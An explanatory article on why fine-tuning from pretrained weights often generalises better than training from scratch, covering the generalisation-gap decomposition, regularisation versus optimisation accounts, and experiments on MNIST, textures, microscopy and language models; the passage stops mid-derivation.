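# Fine-tuning versus training from scratch: how a pretrained starting point regularises a neural network

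## Fine-tuning, training from scratch and the generalisation gap

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input might be the pixels of a photograph, and its output a probability for each of 102 kinds of flower. Arithmetic with the weights transforms the input into the output layer by layer. Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs agree with the right answers on a collection of examples, called the training set.

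A loss puts a number on the disagreement. Li, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning*, write the usual objective for an image classifier as

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

Here θ is the set of all weights, N is the number of training examples, f(xᵢ, θ) is the network's output on example i, and yᵢ is the right answer. The function ℓ is large when the output and the answer differ, and its average over the examples is the training loss. The term with λ, called weight decay, penalises large weights, and λ may be zero. Gradient descent works out which direction of change in each weight lowers L, moves every weight a small step in that direction, and repeats. The people running it choose hyperparameters such as the step size (the learning rate), λ, and the number of passes through the training set (epochs).

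Gradient descent starts from a random initialisation by default. In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) drew each initial weight uniformly between −1/√k and 1/√k, where k is the number of connections feeding into the unit.

Researchers want a network to perform well on examples outside the training set, so they hold back a separate test set. The Oxford Flowers collection has 2,040 training photographs and 6,149 test photographs. A network with tens of millions of weights can classify all 2,040 training photographs correctly partly by relying on accidental patterns, such as a recurring background, that don't help it classify the test photographs. This is called overfitting, where the training error (the share of training examples the network gets wrong) is low and the test error is much higher.

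Training from scratch runs gradient descent on the flower photographs from random weights. Fine-tuning runs it on the same photographs from weights already trained on other data (pretraining), often the 1.28 million labelled pictures of ImageNet. Architecture, target data and training loss stay the same, so the only difference, as Li and colleagues put it, is the initialisation. One exception is the last layer, which practitioners usually replace with a new random one because ImageNet's categories differ from the flower set's.

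Fine-tuning and training from scratch often reach about the same training loss but give different performance on unseen data, as *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* (2019) reports for the language model BERT. When the fine-tuned network does better on unseen data despite a similar training loss, the pretrained start is acting as a regulariser, which is anything that improves performance on unseen data without improving the fit to the training data.

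### The gap, and why it is not the same as being better

A model's generalisation gap is its test error minus its training error. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) defines it more strictly as the population risk minus the training error, where the population risk is the average error over everything the data source could produce. Test error only estimates the population risk. On a test set of 1,000 examples, an error of 0.12 has sampling noise of about 0.01.

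Since test error is training error plus gap, the advantage of fine-tuning splits exactly into two pieces:

test(scratch) − test(fine-tuned) = [gap(scratch) − gap(fine-tuned)] + [train(scratch) − train(fine-tuned)]

Suppose the two networks come out like this:

| | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The fine-tuned network's generalisation gap is 0.10 smaller than that of the network trained from scratch, but its training error is 0.02 higher (0.02 versus 0.00). Its test error is therefore 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 lower.

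If the fine-tuned network instead had a training error of 0.25 and a test error of 0.28, its gap would shrink to 0.03, far below the scratch network's 0.20, but the model would be worse. A network that guesses at random among ten classes has a gap of zero. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the same point with random labels, where no model can do well on the test set. A simple class of models would have a high training error and a small gap, while deep networks fit the random labels almost perfectly and have a large gap.

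The distinction also matters for theory, because many theorems bound the gap but not the test error. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) start from a hand-built network and prove, under a stability condition, a bound on the gap proportional to how far the weights may move from that network. The bound is tightest at distance zero, where the network is still its starting point, which may be a poor classifier.

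If the fine-tuned network and the network trained from scratch both fit every training example, as large networks often do, both training errors are zero. Each network's generalisation gap then equals its test error, so the advantage of fine-tuning is exactly the difference between the two gaps. A classifier with zero training error can still have a positive training loss, so two networks with the same training error may have different training losses. Splitting the advantage into a difference in training performance and a difference in gaps therefore works only if the training and test values for both networks use the same measure.

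Some papers use "generalisation gap" differently. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (2021) uses it for the difference in test accuracy between two networks, one of which began training on a subset of the data (a warm start). This difference is a test advantage with the sign reversed, and it can be large even when the two networks have similar gaps in the sense used here.

### How a starting point can pick the solution

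An overparameterised network has more weights than it needs to fit the training set. It has a great many interpolating solutions, which are settings of the weights that fit every training example exactly. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) states that for large networks the vast majority of these "would horribly overfit", yet gradient descent without any penalty tends to find solutions that generalise reasonably well.

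Explicit regularisation adds something to training on purpose, such as weight decay, to improve generalisation. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) concluded that such additions may help but are neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. Implicit regularisation is a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the optimiser and the starting point, with no penalty in the loss.

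The effect of the starting point on generalisation appears even in a model with two weights. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let there be one training example, with input (1, 1) and right answer 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit it perfectly. The gradient is the same for both weights, so gradient descent shifts them by equal amounts and the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes. Training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1). Training from (1.8, 0.4), weights learned on a related task, ends at (1.7, 0.3). If the true weights are (1.6, 0.4), the right answer for the new input (1, 0) is 1.6. Both trained models have zero training loss, but for this input the one that started at zero outputs 1.0 and the pretrained one outputs 1.7.

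The same mechanism hurts generalisation when the earlier task was misleading. Training that starts from (0.4, 1.8) ends at (0.3, 1.7), which gives 0.3 on the new input, much worse than the result without pretraining.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, by Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson, gives the general version for linear regression with more weights than examples. Training leaves unchanged whatever part of the starting weights has no effect on predictions for the training inputs. Weight decay changes this. In the two-weight example, any positive λ leaves a single best solution, with w₁ = w₂, and gradient descent reaches it from every start if run for long enough, so the final weights no longer depend on pretraining.

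The weights a deep network ends up with depend on where training starts, because its loss surface has many separate valleys, or basins. Erhan and colleagues divide the space of weights into basins Rₖ of volume vₖ, and let πₖ be the probability that pretraining leaves the weights in basin k. Starting from pretrained weights then resembles adding a penalty of −log(πₖ/vₖ) for ending up in basin k, which is very large for basins that pretraining almost never reaches. Random initialisation has different probabilities, rₖ, and so a different penalty. They offer this as an illustration, since nobody can compute the πₖ.

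How much the pretrained starting point influences the fine-tuned network also depends on the set-up. For a simplified family of linear networks, *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies limiting regimes in which the inductive bias of fine-tuning does not depend on pretraining.

### Regularisation or optimisation

Many solutions fit the training set about equally well, and the regularisation account is that pretraining steers gradient descent towards ones that generalise better. The competing optimisation account is that pretraining only makes a good solution quicker or easier to reach.

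The optimisation account has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, pretraining saves time, but a randomly initialised network catches up if it trains for long enough. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) argues for this in object detection, except when the target set is very small. In the strong version, a randomly initialised network gets stuck and never fits the training data as well as a pretrained one. Erhan and colleagues, who favoured the regularisation account, treated the strong version as the main alternative to test.

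The accounts lead to different expectations:

| | Regularisation | Optimisation: saves time | Optimisation: reaches a deeper minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training error | Fine-tuned equal or higher | Equal, given enough steps | Fine-tuned lower |
| Test error at equal training error | Fine-tuned lower | Equal | Equal |
| Final test error | Fine-tuned lower | Equal, given enough steps | Fine-tuned lower |
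| Very large target data | Advantage fades | No advantage, given enough steps | Advantage stays |

Comparing test error at the same training loss is the most useful way to distinguish regularisation from the strong optimisation account. Final test error cannot distinguish them, because the fine-tuned network should do better than the one trained from scratch under both. Varying network size also helps, because a regulariser should help large networks most and may hurt small ones that already have too little capacity.

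The last row is less clear-cut than it looks. The benefit of an ordinary regulariser such as weight decay fades with more data, because the data alone increasingly determine the answer. But Erhan and colleagues argue that a starting point is an unusual regulariser. If early training fixes the basin and the weights never leave it, more data will not change the basin, and the advantage persists. With nearly unlimited data, each network's gap goes to zero, so by the decomposition any remaining test advantage has to appear as a lower training error, which is also what the strong optimisation account predicts. In that limit, the two accounts can't be distinguished by error figures alone. Erhan and colleagues say the two explanations are not mutually exclusive.

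### What a fair comparison has to control

By definition, fine-tuning and training from scratch differ only in their starting weights. In experiments, other things usually differ too, and these can produce fine-tuning's advantage in at least four ways.

Comparisons between fine-tuning and training from scratch depend on hyperparameters, because a learning rate that suits pretrained weights may be far too low for random ones. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tuned each arm separately, searching learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1 for fine-tuning and from 0.001 to 1.0 for the random start, which also did best with more weight decay. Separate tuning is the fair way to find out which procedure is better, but it makes the reason harder to identify because the arms then differ in explicit regularisation as well as starting point. Identical settings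 isolate the effect of the starting point but handicap whichever arm they don't suit. He et al. mostly used identical settings, tuned for fine-tuning, so a tie in their experiments is strong evidence for the random start, while a loss is weaker evidence against it.

Training length also affects the comparison. A randomly initialised network has to learn edges and textures that pretrained weights already encode, and Kornblith and colleagues found that training from scratch always benefited from more training time, whereas fine-tuning did not always do so. If both get the same short schedule, a difference in training speed can therefore look like a difference in generalisation. Li and colleagues fine-tuned for 300 epochs and trained from scratch for 600. Stopping early also affects the comparison, because it is a form of regularisation and changes the training errors being compared.

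A fine-tuned network has learned from the pretraining set as well as the target set, so counting only target examples understates the data it has seen. Kaiming He and colleagues counted the training images for detection on COCO, which has about 118,000 of them. Pretraining on 1.28 million ImageNet images for 100 epochs presents 128 million images, and fine-tuning for about 24 epochs adds roughly 3 million. Training from scratch for about 72 epochs presents 8.5 million in total. Because COCO images are much larger, both approaches process about 9 trillion pixels. It is unclear which count is right, and no schedule can give the scratch run the same variety of images. The extra data are the point of pretraining, but the claim that fine-tuning generalises better from the same data is true only if "the same data" means the target data.

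The last and worst problem is leakage, because its effect looks like regularisation. If target test examples appear in the pretraining data, the pretrained network may have memorised their answers. Its test error can then fall without any change in its training error on the target set, so the whole effect appears in the gap term of the decomposition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, planted copies of a mathematics test set in the pretraining data of small language models. Scores jumped at around 100 copies and fell back to the baseline when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Later fine-tuning lowered test loss in lightly contaminated models and raised it in heavily contaminated ones, partly because the models forgot what they had memorised. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) describes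 earlier work that separately measures whether a model can reproduce leaked examples straight after pretraining and whether it can use them to classify correctly after fine-tuning.

Models that people now download to fine-tune can already have memorised benchmark test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models (language models that have been pretrained but not fine-tuned) a few solved examples from a benchmark and let them continue the text. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 85% of the OpenBookQA test questions with their answers, none of which were in its input, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base produced none of them. A fine-tuning study on OpenBookQA could therefore report a large or small advantage over training from scratch depending on which of these two models it started from. A newly written test set is the simplest way to find out how much of that advantage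 remains without memorised answers.

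## Experiments that compare training error with test error

Splitting the advantage of fine-tuning into its two terms requires the training error and test error of both networks. Many papers report only the test errors, which show whether pretraining helped but not how.

In 2010, Erhan and colleagues measured training and test error for pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch. Their networks were tiny by today's standards and their images were simple, but the team trained hundreds of copies of each network and tracked both errors throughout training, which several much larger studies since then have not done.

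### Handwritten digits

Most of the experiments used MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 grey pixels. The networks had one to five hidden layers between input and output. Erhan and colleagues pretrained them one layer at a time, without using the labels. In the denoising version, they set a random subset of a layer's inputs to zero and trained the layer so that the original inputs could be reconstructed from its output. They then kept that layer fixed and trained the next one in the same way on its output. Another version, in which each layer was a restricted Boltzmann machine (a simple probabilistic model of its input), gave similar results. After pretraining, they added a new classification layer on top and fine-tuned the whole network on the labelled digits.

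Pretraining used only the MNIST training images, so the pretrained and randomly initialised networks saw the same pictures. The pretrained network did get extra computation, 50 passes through the images for each layer. The researchers chose hyperparameters separately for each method on held-out validation images, using ten random seeds per setting. They then fixed the best settings and trained up to 400 more networks per method and depth, each from a different seed.

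Test error fell steadily from one hidden layer to four in pretrained networks, but rose after two layers in networks trained from scratch. With five layers, the pretrained networks did worse than with four, and the networks trained from scratch failed to train at all. As depth grew, results also varied much more from seed to seed among networks trained from scratch, while the spread among pretrained networks stayed about the same up to four layers.

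The researchers plotted test loss against training loss after every pass through the data, for 400 pretrained networks and 400 trained from scratch. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the network gives to the right digit, averaged over the images. At the same training loss, the pretrained networks consistently had lower test loss, which favours the regularisation account.

The effect of pretraining on the final training cost depended on depth. Pretrained networks with more than one hidden layer ended with a higher training cost than networks trained from scratch, as expected from a regulariser. With one hidden layer, the pretrained networks ended with a lower cost, which may reflect better optimisation. (One figure caption in the paper reverses the one-layer result, but the main text twice gives it as lower.) Erhan and colleagues suggest that each extra layer of label-free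 training may lose some information about which digit the image shows, and that this information is hard to recover by fine-tuning in deep networks, but they didn't test this.

An earlier experiment had supported the optimisation account. In 2007 Bengio and others limited the top hidden layer to 20 units, so that the network couldn't fit the training set with its top layers alone, and found that pretraining lowered both training and test error. But they had stopped training early. When Erhan and colleagues repeated the experiment without early stopping, the pretrained networks had higher training error but still had lower test error. Early stopping had probably kept the randomly initialised networks from fitting the training set as closely as they could.

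They also compared pretraining the bottom layer, the bottom two or all three layers of a three-layer network, and initialised the rest randomly. On MNIST, each additional pretrained layer improved generalisation but raised the final training error.

The effect of pretraining also depended on layer size. The researchers tried hidden layers of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 units, and pretraining helped the large networks at every depth but hurt the small ones, as expected of a regulariser. Their explanation is that label-free training fills the hidden units with whatever varies most across the images, and only some of that variation helps to tell digits apart. The useful features fit alongside the rest in a layer of 800 units but may not in a layer of 25.

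Ordinary weight penalties did not reproduce the benefit of pretraining. On MNIST, a small penalty could help a network trained from scratch, but far less than pretraining did.

### Is it only the size of the weights?

Pretraining without labels makes the weights larger, and the scale of the initial weights affects how well gradient descent works. This alone might explain the benefit of pretraining, so a random start with a better scale might do just as well.

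Erhan and colleagues tested this by making a histogram of the pretrained weights in each layer and drawing new weights independently from it. The new weights had the same distribution of values as the pretrained ones but none of their arrangement. Fine-tuning from each kind of start gave these test errors on MNIST, in per cent, with standard deviations across seeds:

| Initial weights | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
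|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 1.81 ± 0.07 | 1.77 ± 0.10 |
| Random, from the histogram | 1.94 ± 0.09 | 1.69 ± 0.11 |
| Pretrained | 1.41 ± 0.07 | 1.37 ± 0.09 |

Drawing the initial weights from a histogram of the pretrained weights gave slightly higher test error than a uniform start with one layer and slightly lower test error with two, though the improvement was not significant. The pretrained start had a test error 0.4 percentage points lower than the uniform start in both cases. So the scale of the weights in each layer doesn't explain the benefit, and the way the weights fit together matters. The control doesn't show whether that arrangement works by regularising or by easing optimisation.

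*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar control for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The pretrained weights were shuffled within each layer before fine-tuning, and the result was scored from 0 (no better than a random start) to 1 (as good as the intact pretrained weights). Two tasks, Haystack and Addition, were highly sensitive to the shuffling. Adding increasing amounts of random noise to the weights instead steadily lowered performance. The paper's emphasis on two tasks suggests that the weight distribution alone preserved more of the benefit on the others, so the 2010 result probably shouldn't be generalised to every architecture.

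### Different functions, not just different weights

Erhan and colleagues also wanted to know whether pretrained and randomly initialised networks reach different solutions. They compared the networks' outputs rather than their weights, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its output. For each network, at each stage of training, they joined its outputs on all the test images into one long vector. They then projected the vectors for 50 pretrained and 50 randomly initialised networks onto a plane.

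The pretrained networks and those trained from scratch started in different regions and stayed there. The pretrained networks occupied a much smaller region and grew more alike during training, whereas those trained from scratch grew less alike. After about seven passes through the data, the paths within each group separated and didn't rejoin, as if each network had settled into a different local minimum. A two-dimensional projection of such long vectors can mislead, but the result fits the idea that a pretrained start limits which solutions gradient descent can reach. The training loss around the pretrained solutions also looked a little flatter.

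### Practically unlimited data

All of these results come from a training set small enough to overfit. Erhan and colleagues then moved to InfiniteMNIST, which produces a practically endless supply of training images by randomly stretching and bending the original MNIST digits. Every network got 10 million updates. The pretrained networks got 2.5 million without labels and then 7.5 million with labels, while the networks trained from scratch got all 10 million with labels.

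The researchers measured online error, the error on each new block of examples as it arrived, which directly estimates generalisation error. The best amount of weight decay on this data was zero, as one would expect of an ordinary regulariser. But the advantage of pretraining did not fade and, if anything, grew. Without pretraining, three-layer networks still did worse than one-layer networks, even though overfitting could hardly be the reason.

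Erhan and colleagues then measured the error of one-layer networks on the 10 million examples used to train them. The pretrained network had the lower error throughout. On the small data set, pretraining had lowered test error but, in the deeper networks, raised training error. Here it lowered both, which indicates better optimisation. In the shorter conference version, they accordingly conclude that pretraining mainly acts as a regulariser, but that the online results call for a more nuanced interpretation.

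They reconcile the two by arguing that early training determines which basin the network ends up in. They propose that training makes the weights larger, which makes the network more nonlinear and so makes it harder for gradient descent to leave its current region. To test this, they took a stream of 10 million examples, replaced one block of a million with ten different random draws while keeping the other nine blocks fixed, and measured how much the trained network's outputs varied. They repeated this for each block. Early examples influenced the final network more than later ones, except for a rise at the very end, which they attributed to the constant learning rate. The outputs of pretrained networks varied less.

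This supports the idea that early training matters, but it doesn't show why the advantage persisted. The InfiniteMNIST runs used one seed, compared with 400 on MNIST. The stream is unlimited, but every image in it is a distorted copy of an existing digit. The random start might also have caught up with more training, since a network that only learns more slowly would still be behind after 10 million updates.

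### Model size and image transformers

The dependence on network size appeared again at a much larger scale. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers at OpenAI on about 100 million web images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, to predict each colour value from the ones before it. During this stage they saw no gap between training and test loss.

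They then turned the models into classifiers for ImageNet pictures, also at 32 by 32 pixels. They removed the final layer, averaged the activations of the last remaining layer over all the pixels and fed the average into a new single-layer classifier. They fine-tuned all the weights. For comparison, they trained the same architectures on the same task from random weights.

Pretraining helped the large models a great deal and the small ones hardly at all. As the fine-tuned models grew, their test loss and error rate both fell along a power law, and this trend continued far past the size at which models trained from scratch began to overfit. Larger models also learned the task faster if they were pretrained, but not if they were trained from scratch. Henighan and colleagues remark that one may see pretraining as "a highly effective regularizer" for the later task.

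The pattern matches the layer-size experiment on MNIST, and the overfitting from scratch supports the regularisation account. But the faster fine-tuning supports the optimisation account equally well, and both effects could be real. Henighan and colleagues don't quote training losses for the classifiers, so readers can't split the advantage into its two terms from the text. They also reused the learning-rate schedule from pretraining, and only their mathematics models had weight decay. If the classifiers had none either, the large networks trained from scratch had little to stop them overfitting, and a better training recipe might have narrowed the difference.

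Pretraining also does not protect a large model from overfitting when the target data are scarce enough. *Technical Report* (2025), on adapting language models to the Q programming language, describes continued training of Qwen-2.5 models of five sizes on a small collection of Q code. The models with 14 and 32 billion weights clearly overfitted, with validation loss reaching a minimum and then rising while training loss kept falling. The models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights showed little sign of overfitting. All five models started from pretrained weights, so the experiment does not compare fine-tuning with training from scratch, but it does show that the smooth trend in the ImageNet experiment has limits.

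### Textures: all four numbers

Zhang and colleagues, whose bound on the gap appeared earlier, also measured test accuracy and the gap for both kinds of start. They created their good start without pretraining, by writing a scattering transform into the weights of a convolutional network. The transform is a fixed cascade of wavelets, small filters that respond to detail at a particular scale and orientation. Because this start carries no extra training data, the experiments show the effect of an informative starting point without the risk that test examples leaked in through pretraining.

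The experiments used four image collections: DTD (textures), EuroSAT (satellite pictures of land use), MINC-2500 (materials) and SuroTex (a large texture collection). Each run trained on a chosen fraction of the data, and runs were repeated with three random seeds and, for DTD, five partitions of the images. Networks with the scattering start trained only the classifier at first, then all the weights. Networks with the random start had the same architecture but trained all the weights from the beginning.

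Subtracting the gap from the test error gives the training error. These are the averages, in per cent, without any penalty on the weights:

| Target data | Start | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, 0.5% of training data | Random | 0.0 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| | Scattering | 0.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| DTD, all training data | Random | 0.7 | 65.9 | 65.2 |
| | Scattering | 8.8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
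| MINC-2500, all training data | Random | 36.5 | 44.6 | 8.1 |
| | Scattering | 22.6 | 42.8 | 20.2 |

On the small EuroSAT sample both networks classify every training image correctly, so the whole 19-point advantage comes from a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. This is a clear case of a starting point acting as a regulariser. On DTD the scattering start is 8 points less accurate on the training images, but its gap is 17 points smaller, so it is 9 points ahead on the test set. The deeper MNIST networks showed the same trade-off.

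On MINC-2500, by contrast, the fine-tuned network has more than twice the gap between training and test error of the network trained from scratch. Its test error is still lower because its training error is 14 points lower, which the decomposition classes as an optimisation advantage. The advantage on the test set is only 1.8 points, and the standard deviation of the random start across seeds is 1.2. The fine-tuned network has the larger gap at every training-set size from 5% of the data upwards, but below 5% the scattering start has the smaller gap. The network trained from scratch still misclassifies more than a third of its training images at the end of training, so it may have needed more time or a different learning rate.

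Zhang and colleagues also measured fine-tuning distance as a fraction of the size of the starting weights, and varied it by adding a penalty on the distance with a strength of 0, 0.1 or 1. Shorter distances tended to go with smaller gaps, which is consistent with their bound. On the full MINC-2500 data, the gap fell from 20.2 points to 5.2 and then 3.0 as the penalty grew, but test accuracy also fell, from 57.2% to 53.3% and then 50.0%. Both penalised runs had lower test accuracy than the plain random start, which reached 55.4%. On DTD, the strongest penalty cut the gap from 48.0 to 42.6 points and lowered test accuracy by about 2.5 points. Freezing the scattering filters gave a gap of only 0.4 points on MINC-2500, with a test accuracy of 40.6%.

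According to the paper's summary, adding ordinary weight decay to the random start shrinks the gap between training and test accuracy but lowers test accuracy. On DTD, the strongest penalty reduced accuracy to 2.5%. Weight decay did better on MINC-2500. With 30% of the training data, the random start reached 49.2% test accuracy with mild weight decay and 44.4% without it, while the unpenalised scattering start reached 47.9%. With all the data, the same penalty lowered the random start's accuracy to 50.7%. The advantage of a good start therefore depends on how well the random start is tuned, and at some training-set sizes a simple penalty is enough to erase it.

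### Microscopy: a careful comparison without training errors

The texture study controls for extra data but not for tuning. Graemer and Di Caprio (2026) took more care over training time in *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*. Their task was to identify which of eight cell lines a cell belongs to from a microscope picture of that cell alone. They used about 1.2 million single-cell crops from LIVECell, a public collection. Cells from the same photograph share lighting and focus, so a network could have scored well on the test set by recognising the photograph. To prevent this, the researchers put all the cells from each photograph in the same set (training, validation or test).

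The experiments compared fine-tuning with training from scratch for EfficientNet-B5, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The fine-tuned models had been pretrained on ImageNet. Both methods used the same data splits, augmentation, optimiser and batch size. Fine-tuning ran for up to 50 epochs and stopped after 5 without improvement, while training from scratch ran for up to 200 and stopped after 15 without improvement.

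EfficientNet-B5 reached 91.35% test accuracy with pretraining and 87.99% without, and ViT-B/16 reached 90.5% and 87.8%. Pretraining raised macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cells and false alarms and weights all cell lines equally, by 4.3 points for EfficientNet-B5 and 3.4 for ViT-B/16. Standard deviations across three seeds were 0.6 points or less. Pretraining mattered more than size. A pretrained EfficientNet-B0, with 4 million weights, reached 90.0% and beat the 28-million-weight EfficientNet-B5 trained from scratch.

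Graemer and Di Caprio call the measured advantage of pretraining conservative because the randomly initialised networks had much longer to train. But both kinds of network used the same learning rate, 0.0001, which may have been too low for the random weights. A more serious problem here is that the paper reports test metrics but no training errors. The pretrained networks are better classifiers, but this could be because they fit the training data better, because they have a smaller gap between training and test error, or both.

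### Language models and other sequence data

For language models, the study of BERT's loss landscape found an example of similar training losses with different results on unseen data. More recent papers tend to report only one part of the comparison.

Some experiments report losses for only one kind of starting point. *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026) fine-tuned a language model on a few hundred competition mathematics problems. The paper used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of added ones, in this case 11.5 million. Validation loss was lowest after 200 iterations, at 0.374, when training loss was 0.210. By iteration 1,000, training loss had fallen to 0.004 and validation loss had risen to 0.826. The gap between them grew from 0.16 to 0.82, even though most of the network's weights were frozen.

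Validation loss also falls and then rises when a model is trained from scratch. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained a language model for 100 passes over the same limited text. Its validation loss was lowest, at 4.015, after 16 passes and rose from then on. The models, texts and tasks differ from those in the mathematics experiments, so the tenfold difference in loss doesn't measure the effect of pretraining.

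Other work compares pretrained and random starts without reporting how well the models fit their training data. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that a model with the architecture of TinyLlama, a small open language model, scored 11.7 on a Portuguese benchmark after training from random weights on 120 billion tokens (word pieces) of Portuguese. A model that started from TinyLlama's own weights, which were trained mainly on English text, scored 27.1 after further training on Portuguese.

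*Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (2025) fine-tunes T5, a language model, to forecast time series such as sensor readings or sales. It compares T5's pretrained weights with random ones over a grid of learning rates and warm-up lengths (the initial period when the learning rate climbs to its full value). The pretrained weights gave lower validation loss across most of the grid, so a poorly chosen learning rate for the random start probably doesn't explain the difference. Validation loss alone doesn't show whether the random networks fitted the training series as well but generalised worse, or never fitted them.

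With very little target data, a network trained from scratch may fail to learn the task at all. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) trained speech recognisers on 82 hours of audio in a new language. Models that started from random weights ended 60 to 77 points behind their pretrained counterparts on the test set. After 8 epochs, one of them, Parakeet, still repeated itself on 1,145 of the 1,250 test clips, which looks more like a failure to learn the task than memorisation of the training set. The learning rate was not tuned for the models with random weights, but the researchers expect better training settings to close only a little of the gap.

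Pretraining can make little difference. *QiYao-I* (2026) compares fine-tuning a forecasting model for irregular time series with training it from scratch, using the same fixed 10% of the data and three seeds. Pretraining cut the mean squared error by 4% on one data set and 10% on another. On a third, USHCN, training from scratch was slightly better for the shorter forecast and slightly worse for the longer one.

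### What a matched design leaves open

The decomposition is easy to interpret when both networks reach zero training error, as on the small EuroSAT sample. Otherwise, the result depends on when training stopped. Graemer and Di Caprio kept the version of each network with the lowest validation loss, which is the sensible way to find the better classifier but stops each network at a different point in its fit. Even if they had published the training errors, a difference between them could be due to the stopping rule. Plotting test loss against training loss for the whole run, as in the MNIST experiments, avoids this problem.

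The gains in the ImageNet and microscopy experiments came partly from the extra pictures the pretrained networks had seen, whereas the MNIST and texture gains came without any extra data.

A study that fine-tunes one pretrained network with several seeds measures how much fine-tuning varies, but not how much the result would change with another pretraining run. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes 278 models that were pretrained with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data, but were otherwise identical. Each was then fine-tuned on the same task. Among models whose final pretraining loss was within 5% of one another, accuracy in the generalisation test after fine-tuning varied 7.2-fold. Pretraining loss explained only 17% of the variation. The 27 models with the lowest loss included just 2 of the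 15 that fine-tuned well, which is no better than picking at random. Success depended on the combination of initial weights and data order, not on either alone.

This differs sharply from the MNIST result, where 400 separately pretrained networks ended up close together. Physics models have behaved more like the MNIST networks. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for computationally demanding physical simulations, tried three initialisations with 1,000 target examples. Pretraining narrowed the spread between runs, and the spread was small compared with the advantage over training from scratch. However, three initialisations may be too few to reveal rare outcomes, since only 15 runs in the 278-model experiment were good.

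The microscopy study used one downloaded set of ImageNet weights for each architecture, so its standard deviations of a few tenths of a point include only the variation from fine-tuning. The 4.3-point gain for EfficientNet-B5 is large enough that weights from a different ImageNet run would probably not reverse it, but the study doesn't show how much of the gain comes from pretraining in general and how much from that particular set of weights.

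## How a nearby starting point limits overfitting

In linear regression with more weights than examples, a good starting point can lower test error without changing the fit to the training data, as it did on the small EuroSAT sample. The model is simple enough that a formula gives the size of the effect.

### The closest solution that fits

Each example has d input numbers, written as a vector x, and a target y = x·w* + noise, where x·w* is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its true weight. The noise has mean zero and variance σ². The model predicts x·w, and gradient descent adjusts w to reduce the squared error on n training examples, with n smaller than d.

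The gradient of the squared error on one example is 2(x·w − y)x, a multiple of the input vector. Every update therefore adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. However long training runs, the total change from the starting point w₀ stays in the span of the training inputs, the set of vectors formed by scaling and adding them. Any part of w₀ perpendicular to all the training inputs does not change.

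Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, show from this that if gradient descent reaches zero training loss, it ends at the interpolating solution closest to w₀. Call that end point ŵ, and let w′ be any other interpolating solution. Both give the same outputs on the training inputs, so the difference w′ − ŵ is perpendicular to all of them, and therefore also to the displacement ŵ − w₀. Pythagoras then gives

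|w′ − w₀|² = |ŵ − w₀|² + |w′ − ŵ|²

so w′ is farther from the start than ŵ is. In the earlier two-weight example, training moved (1.8, 0.4) to (1.7, 0.3), which is the nearest point where the two weights sum to 2.

The result also holds for stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a random subset of the examples. It doesn't hold for every optimiser. With natural gradient descent, which rescales the gradient differently at each point, the solution can depend on the step size. The result also depends on the loss function. With the logistic loss, common in classification, no finite weights bring the loss to zero. If a linear classifier can separate the training examples, its weights grow forever, and their direction approaches the separator with the widest margin, which depends only on the data. Shachaf and colleagues therefore say it is unclear why fine-tuning helps in this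 setting, although in practice it often does. One possible reason is that people stop training long before the weights approach that direction.

### The expected error

Suppose the inputs are isotropic Gaussian, meaning that each input number is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared error on new examples is then σ² + |ŵ − w*|². No model can remove the σ², so the excess test error is |ŵ − w*|². The error in the trained weights has two parts:

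ŵ − w* = (I − P)(w₀ − w*) + X⁺ε

Here X is the matrix with the training inputs as rows, ε is the vector of noise in the training answers, P projects onto the span of the inputs, and X⁺ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ converts errors in the answers into changes in the weights. The n inputs span a subspace with a random orientation, which on average contains a fraction n/d of the squared length of any fixed vector. Training removes that fraction of the initial error and leaves the rest. The noise part has expected squared length σ² times the average trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, which is n/(d − n − 1) for Gaussian inputs. For d ≥ n + 2, the expected excess test error is therefore

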